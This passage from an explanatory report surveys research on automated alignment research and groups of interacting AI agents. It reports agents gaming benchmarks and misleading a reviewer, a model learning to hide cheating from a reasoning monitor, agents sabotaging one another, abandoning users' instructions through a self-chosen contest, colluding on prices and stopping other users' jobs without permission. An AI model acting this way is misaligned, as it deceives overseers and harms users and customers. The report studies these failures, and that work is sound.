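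The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method's result on each was the share of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The system combined these shares with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. The system also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark for each fault was kept secret from them altogether.

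The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. For the grants fund, this suggests using several different reading tests and keeping at least one secret from the project agents.

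#### What people contributed

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

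The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150 noisy ones, so it probably included some luck. The paper points out both problems and treats the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents supply many promising methods and people refine them. Agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

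In a further test, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups of runs did about equally well. But people had already picked the faults and validated the benchmarks without the agents' involvement, and those decisions determined what counted as progress.

Anthropic's earlier project, *Automated alignment researchers*, divided roles in a similar way. Nine agents worked on a training problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of a performance gap. Closing it fully would have meant matching a model trained on correct answers. People had defined the gap and supplied a way to measure it.

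One experiment in the newer study came closer to a closed loop. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and automated audits scored the trained model's behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The data contained only about 2,400 examples. The audits covered the same ten faults the agent was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall as the released version.

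#### Cheating and the monitor

The checks on results in these experiments were less rigorous than a proof checker. Some benchmarks used a language model to grade answers, and the agents and the monitor that approved their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases.

Cheating was confirmed in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Resubmission was the only kind that ever succeeded, and only one resubmitted method reached the top three for its fault.

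The true number may be higher than 39, because the monitor could share a blind spot with the agents and accept a shortcut that they also treat as legitimate. The secret benchmark offers separate protection because it does not depend on the monitor. The operating system kept the benchmark's data out of the agents' reach. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, so a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

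Human review of such runs is also difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. At other times, agents followed the metric but misunderstood the purpose of the task. The donor of the grants fund would face the same difficulty if she came back after a year and tried to work out what had happened from the agents' reports.

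### Open judgement

Many decisions have to be made before there is anything to measure. A research council must choose which projects to fund before it knows their results, and so must the fund's board agent when it chooses reading programmes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make such choices the way experienced researchers do.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test set consisted of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who reported strong confidence had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. AI models had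 to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time and the lowest-scoring model about 41%, while guessing would give 50%. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. If the 92 pairs were independent, guessing would typically score within about five points of 50%, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The evidence is weaker still because the pairs came from 50 proposals, some of which appeared in ten pairs.

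Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Every other model in the test scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study. A model can therefore be excellent at producing research that a benchmark can score but poor at predicting which proposals experts will like.

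#### How the models went wrong

Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The test averaged the results from both orders, but models more sensitive to order still tended to score worse. A fund that showed its evaluators each pair of reports in only one order could move money based on which report came first.

Many of the models also focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The grants fund could easily have a similar problem. If evaluators score a report by how closely it follows the board agent's stated target, project agents can score well by repeating the target's wording.

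Examples of researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a researcher liked. Those rules might predict a researcher's preferences without indicating whether a project is good.

#### How good the human standard was

The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, and higher when the scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views on what makes research valuable.

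The 77% figure therefore describes unusually clear cases and would overstate how often experts agree on ordinary proposals. It also measures only agreement with other people, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. A model that disagrees with the experts could be right, but a score near chance is no evidence that it is.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and a longer test might raise both scores. But a closed institution would be under pressure to judge just as quickly, because speed is one of the main reasons for using agents.

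Human and AI raters have also disagreed outside safety research. For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), two human experts rated the safety features of 15 published designs for AI trading systems. When a language model assessed the same designs, 53% of its individual ratings differed from the experts' ratings. Wang and Saxena used only the human ratings and concluded that such detailed scoring still requires human expertise.

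*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak judgement could have serious consequences even if no agent intends harm. Agents might do most of the research on whether a new AI system is safe, with people combining the findings into one overall conclusion. If people treat findings with correlated errors as independent, the conclusion can be wrong even when no single finding is, a problem that also occurs in human research.

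### Whether judges share the doer's mistakes

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied it using summaries of news articles. They trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text and found that the models that were better at this showed stronger self-preference. This suggests that part of the bias comes from familiarity with the text. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

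Removing the author's name from a report would not stop a model from favouring its own work, because a model can recognise its own style. A fund could test for this bias by having two models write reports on the same projects and each score both sets. If each model favours its own reports on projects whose results are already known to be equal, the scores are biased.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every TASTE pair, so self-preference cannot explain the poor results. Judges can therefore be inaccurate for reasons other than favouritism. Even a generally accurate judge can show favouritism by missing the few errors that it would have made itself.

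#### Errors across different models

Using a judge from another developer removes only some of the overlap between the judge's errors and those of the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models chose among them at random, the figure would be 33%. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

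The most accurate judges may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other, so a panel of the three best models could be less useful than their individual results suggest. Adding a much weaker model might make the panel more diverse, but it would also add errors of its own.

An estimate from forecasting comes closer to the correlation r in the formula for the effective number of judges. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their developers had tuned the models on human preferences, a common step in making them more helpful. If the forecasters' errors were equally large and every pair had the same correlation, that correlation would be

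r = (10/1.4 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.68

At this value, 0.68, even an unlimited number of forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The grants fund's three evaluators would be equivalent to about 1.3, so the second and third together would add less than a third of an independent judge. Forecasting events differs from marking reports, and the fund's own value could be much higher or lower. But 0.68 is above the 0.5 in the earlier example of ten judges, where the extra judges in a large panel already seemed to add too little to justify using them.

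Correlated errors are less of a problem when the other judge is a simple program. A spreadsheet that compares a project's reported number of pupils with the schools' registers is much less capable than a language model, but how well the report is written doesn't affect the comparison. The spreadsheet can only check what somebody listed in advance, so it would complement the evaluators without replacing them.

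#### When a panel discards the right answer

The effective number applies to a panel that averages its members' scores. Panels that discuss a case can do worse, because a correct member may give way to the others. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) summarises a study by Gu and colleagues that covered 3,600 medical cases and six ways of organising a group of agents. The groups suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24–38% of cases, depending on the data. They also lost important evidence when combining their views, and sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer because the agents shared an underlying weakness.

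The grants fund should record each evaluator's score before any discussion. If one evaluator gives a report 20 and the other two give it 90, the average of 67 hides the disagreement that most deserves investigation. The fund would still need a person or an outside test to find out which evaluator was right.

Some AI judges tend to favor one verdict regardless of the facts. Seck tested AI systems on 11 appeals against a health insurer's refusal to approve treatment. When prompted in either of two standard ways, a model tended to overturn the refusal whether or not the patient met the criteria. It was right in 55% of cases with one method and 45% with the other. Since the set was balanced, a judge that overturned every refusal would have done about as well. With each method, the model made five or six errors without flagging the case for human review.

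Seck's own system was right in 91% of cases and sent its mistakes to a person for review. It separates steps such as gathering evidence, checking rules and challenging the conclusion, and its rules determine which decisions must wait for approval. These results are encouraging, but Seck designed both the system and the test. The test had only 11 cases, so one case changes the accuracy by nine percentage points.

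An evaluator's default verdict is easy to miss if most cases deserve it. Suppose 95% of the reports the grants fund receives describe decent projects. An evaluator that approves every report will be right 95% of the time and will never catch a bad project. The donor would learn much more about the evaluator by mixing in reports on projects she knows have failed.

The Agents4Science conference in 2025 used AI agents as both authors and reviewers, although people judged the leading papers at the end. It showed that agents can fill both roles well enough to produce a programme of talks. It would take longer to find out whether the reviewers picked the right papers, for example by checking which findings other researchers can replicate.

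### Optimising against a judge

All of these tests measure a judge on work that already exists. In a closed loop, the agents doing the work can also learn from the judge's verdicts and adapt to them. A judge that is right 90% of the time on ordinary reports may do much worse once those agents have learned which reports it gets wrong.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also tried using this reasoning in training. They gave a model coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model monitored the reasoning, and training penalised the first for signs that it intended to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned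 to hide its intentions and went on cheating, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

A model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. The same could happen in the grants fund if the board agent cut the budget of every project whose report mentioned absent children. Some projects might improve attendance, but it would be easier to stop mentioning absences.

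An agent can also adapt to a judge without further training. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, an agent trying to use training data that resembled a benchmark planned how to describe the data so that the reviewer would approve it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's latest model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, but the weakness he describes is serious for an agent whose only judge is another AI system.

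Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The grants fund could follow a similar rule by letting evaluators read the project agents' working notes without using them to set scores or budgets. An agent would then have less to gain from hiding a problem in its notes. But if the notes showed that a project was failing, the board agent would have to wait for the reading tests or other evidence to confirm it before changing the project's budget.

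## Experiments on groups of interacting agents

The grants fund's project agents respond to their judges, but they also compete for the same money, buy from the same suppliers and can learn from one another's reports. Researchers have put groups of agents in comparable positions, with no person taking part once the experiment starts. Some of the failures resemble those of human committees and cartels, and others arise because the agents are so alike.

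Many of the results come from Anthropic's August 2026 study of its own models. Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are tiers of Claude in increasing order of capability, and a higher number means a newer version.

### Sameness

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time to write a computer game. Each had to name its branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

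Agents that choose the same branch name lose a few minutes, but making the same choice is more dangerous when they share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents' similarity may not fully explain this, because any agent that sees others asking more often has a reason to do the same.

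Giving each agent a different arbitrary number can keep a group from all making the same choice, though it can't supply knowledge that all the agents lack. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could each request resource A, request resource B or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. For one model, roughly three-quarters of all choices were for A, which was close to the right mix overall but did not guarantee the right mix within each group. When every agent in a group received a different number, the overall share hardly changed, but choices within groups became more mixed and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs.

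#### Agreeing on an arbitrary convention

Agents in a group can also become more alike as they interact. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026). Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it every other agent's current choice and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

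Most models followed it anyway, in a pattern that fits a formula physicists use for magnets. If m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, the chance that an agent picks the first option is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The majority force, β, measures how strongly a model tends to follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks that option about 60% of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. With β = 2, the agent picks it 69% of the time, and the majority grows until nearly everyone agrees.

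Complete agreement takes a stronger pull (a higher β) in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has about an e^(−2β) chance of switching at its next turn, so a group of N agents will usually contain a dissenter unless β is above roughly (ln N)/2. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could reach agreement to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. These models are now several generations old, and the GPT-4 Turbo simulation with 1,000 agents was a single run.

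It is not clear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents recognised a 75–25 split at every group size. It therefore attributes the limit to agents' difficulty in noticing a slight majority in a long list. But De Marzo and colleagues found that models did about equally well at simple counting in long and short lists, so miscounting is unlikely to be the full explanation.

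The university's announcement on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these groups with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly socialise without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because, as Öz points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices.

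#### When the majority is wrong

Conformity can do more harm when the choice matters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics such as social justice and the environment. In one example, groups of 50 agents that began evenly split moved to the opinion the model favoured, but groups that began with a large enough majority for the other opinion settled on that one and stayed there. For Gemma 3 27B, the theory predicts that this can happen with more than 60% of the pairs. The paper calls the outcome misaligned because it contradicts the model's own leaning, which isn't necessarily the better opinion.

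Temporary pressure can have the same effect. After 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined one group of 50, the group adopted that opinion and kept it after they left. However, 35 out of 85 is a large faction, and on a different topic even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

Agents also conform on questions that have a right answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related study in which models compared the lengths of lines perfectly when alone. They began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen those answers, especially if the group's members were said to be scientists or judges. This is another reason for the grants fund to record its evaluators' scores before any discussion.

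Testing one agent, or a few, may not show which option a large group will choose. In the game used in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), random pairs of agents score points by choosing the same word, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. With one pair of words, GPT-4o agents began with no preference, but groups of three settled on one particular word 60% of the time, groups of 100 did so 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 always did. With another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other. To make large groups practical, the simulations used choice probabilities recorded from each model, which closely matched what the models did when the researchers ran them directly.

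### Collusion on price

Competition keeps prices down because sellers gain customers by undercutting each other. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all the direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

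Customers pay too much whether sellers agree on high prices or reach them without an agreement. The second case is harder to prosecute because competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Lee builds on a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agents quickly reached high prices without communicating. Both sellers in that experiment ran the same model, which left open whether competitors with different models would behave the same way.

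Lee simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning set to the minimum. Each product cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34, so keeping prices high meant giving up an easy gain. Lee ran each combination of sellers 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

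Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the level that would maximise joint profit. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Among the mixed markets, only those with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Gemini usually led prices upwards, yet it earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek rivals, which priced slightly below it. A regulator looking for the firm that raised prices could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

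Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic about differences between sellers. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a patient agent is told to maximise profit over a long period, and a short-sighted one mainly pursues immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
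| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, although prices were higher with three sellers than with two. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee's Claude agents colluded strongly in a market of four, so the number of sellers alone does not reliably prevent collusion. The two studies used different models and instructions and gave their agents different information, and any of these could explain the different results.

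The information agents receive may matter most. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what pricing agents could see. On an index where 0 is the competitive price level and 1 maximises joint profit, agents with a full record of past prices, including their rivals', scored near 1. Hiding the rivals' prices roughly halved the index, as did replacing the record with a summary. The index fell to 0.13 when the researchers made both changes and also had the agent choose a range of likely prices once every 50 rounds instead of one price each round. Each arrangement had only five runs, and some results varied widely.

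Hiding rivals' prices does not always keep prices competitive. In a single run with two differently designed agents, one agent could not see the other's price but learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The other kept returning to a high price, and both agents' prices stayed well above the competitive level for much of the time. Lee also cites a study in which forbidding collusion in the prompt failed, while outside enforcement reduced it.

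The project agents in the grants fund don't set prices, but they could reach a similar arrangement over effort. If each could see the others' targets, all might learn that a low target is safe as long as nobody sets a higher one. The board agent would then see ten similar targets, take them as a sign of what is achievable, and set its own target to match.

### Facts that never reach the decision

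Suppose four evaluators must choose between two reading courses. All four know that the first is cheap and popular. Each also knows a different fact in favour of the second, and together those facts show that it is much better. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property, and each agent voted after a discussion. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups therefore did worse than the 50% expected from random choice, as one would expect when the facts everyone shares point to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors arose in discussion. Each model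 took part in 400 runs, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is unlikely to be luck.

Human groups fail at this task in the same way. People talk about what everyone already knows, and someone who knows something the others don't either keeps quiet or drops it once a consensus forms.

Simply telling agents to trust one another more would make them easier to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could work out which by comparing reports that overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But an agent that dismisses every surprising report will ignore the lone evaluator who is right. Reputation and cross-examination help people decide which reports to believe, and Anthropic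 points out that agents have no equivalent yet.

### Conflicting orders

Agents can also receive conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of one model to move the same server program from Python to another programming language, but assigned each copy a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours and extensive permissions on their shared machine.

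All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. The agents stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work, becoming more aggressive as the conflict went on. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent forced the others out or were still unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

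This is a large improvement, but greater capability did not make the agents consistently gentler. Mythos agents often locked the others out before reversing course and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to get things done is separate from its willingness to cooperate, and that a more capable model can use force sooner.

#### The contest the agents designed

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a contest in which each would build its version of the program and they would keep the one that performed best. The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost to the one assigned to Rust, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

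This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents setting a goal, pursuing it and judging the result among themselves. People had set up the original conflict, but the agents chose to find out which language performed best and agreed to be bound by the answer. No person had asked for or approved this new objective.

The contest was better than sabotage, and because it measured working programs, an agent could not win by argument alone. However, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its written reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Objective measurement offers limited protection when an interested party helps choose what to measure. A user who wanted Go because her staff knew how to maintain it would have lost on a criterion unrelated to that reason.

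The 98% figure is therefore a poor measure of whether the agents served their users well. At most one of the three users could have had the language they asked for, and the choice belonged to the people involved. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which was a better result than a contest. The grants fund's project agents have nobody to ask, so they could agree on a fair-looking contest for next quarter's money, and the donor would never know that it had replaced her goal.

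### Diluted responsibility

Most teams divide up a task, and agents can do this well when the parts are independent. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it also processed about four times as much text. About half of the flaws it found were outside the areas where the separate agents had to look. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient.

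Results were worse when the parts depended on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes that never became part of the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the models produced bad games, and making one agent the chief executive hardly changed the outcome.

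#### Safety in a team

A team can also finish its work and still neglect something that a single agent would have noticed. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) with a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient, discharge costs $500 and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

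Either one agent wrote the program, or a manager and eight programmers who could not message one another wrote it as a team. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same model. With some models, the team's program caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The share was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

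On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A more capable model is therefore not reliably safer in a team, and its result on one task doesn't predict its result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer wrote only its own small part of the system, which is usually what a user wants. But the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it.

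Across all the models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' did. The difference fell to 4 points after the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the difference. A language model identified the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

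#### Which remedies worked

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was not dependable. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished product and allowed to change any file.

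The lead and the document seem to help in different ways. The lead made teams more likely to test the whole program and repair it, while the document made the programmers more cautious but didn't increase testing. Together they brought most teams close to the single agent, although teams running on Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task. A similar combination worked when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical clients. In those teams, an ethics lead had authority from outside the normal chain of command.

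A leader's powers may explain why a safety lead helped when a chief executive did not. The chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment assigned work, while the safety lead had to examine the result and could fix it. The comparison is only suggestive, since one experiment measured the quality of a game and the other measured safety.

Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's behaviour as the standard, but the sepsis task has no correct balance between lives and cost. A team that missed more cases also spent less, and a hospital might reject both programs. The experiment still shows that organising the same model differently can change which goal it sacrifices. In the grants fund, each project agent could deliver its own books or lessons while no agent made sure the children could read. A lead agent might do that, but it would need the schools' test results to do it well.

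### Sharing a limited resource

The agents on the sepsis team worked for the same client, but agents that serve different people may have to share something that none of their users owns. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, an early test that used the outcome of a game to measure whether groups of agents would use a common resource sustainably. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied similar problems in everyday tasks, such as booking appointments and ordering food.

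The study compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. It covered 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for the two Claude models in three of the four settings.

| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
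|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed work, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: value released, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a specific request. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

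The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, on average about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a fund that looked only at total output might reward the agents that interfered.

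At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed. Some scenarios spread the facts about an urgent patient over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents could not message one another (81% against 69.5%), perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

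Timing caused problems in the food orders and bookings. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but the agent had the request in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of them.

#### Remedies that did not transfer

A lead agent helped with the computing budget. When its instructions told it to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent. For food orders and bookings, letting only a lead complete the purchase was no better than running the task again. A software rule that blocked the purchase until the agent had read all its messages worked better. With this rule, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun unchanged.

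Clinic teams improved most when their instructions told them to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5, compared with 84.3% for the single agent, which did not receive those instructions. The result therefore shows that the agents were capable of the task, but not that a team is better. Paliskara and colleagues add that agents belonging to strangers may have no lead or shared instructions when they meet.

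### Short tests with copies of one model

Experiments like these are good at identifying causes. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the model and the task the same and changed only how the agents were organised. They typically ran each version in a comparison about 30 times. But the failure rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the conflicts into the tasks. The sepsis team could not meet both of its goals, and the jobs in the computing experiment needed more than the budget allowed.

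Experiments that use copies of one model probably overstate how similar agents will be elsewhere. Anthropic expects agents outside these experiments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. But variety does not make a group predictable. In Lee's markets, two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling, whatever the other two were. Averaging the results for each model would not have predicted this.

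The evidence on teams also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. Its fellowship programme supported both *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only its Claude models. Claude models also judged some of the behaviour in both studies, including whether an agent had made something up. Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgements against human ones, though they scored the main outcomes mechanically.

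Long experiments take a lot of compute. Running the 74 scenarios in Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark once, with a separate Opus 5 agent for each user, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Most groups therefore work on a task that ends within minutes or hours. They have little chance to build reputations, learn from a bad quarter or get used to a lower standard.

A short test can also end before the failure appears. In one 300-round run by Bichler and colleagues, four sellers tried to raise prices early on and failed. From round 74 until the end, they all charged the maximum, which a 50-round test would not have shown.

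## Simulated markets with language-model traders

Researchers can ask a language model what it would do as prices fall, even though they cannot rerun the trading programs of 2010. Several teams have asked models this question and then put the models, or simulated traders that behave like them, into artificial markets. Some of these markets crash, while others are calmer than markets with human traders.

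### From one trader's habits to a crowd

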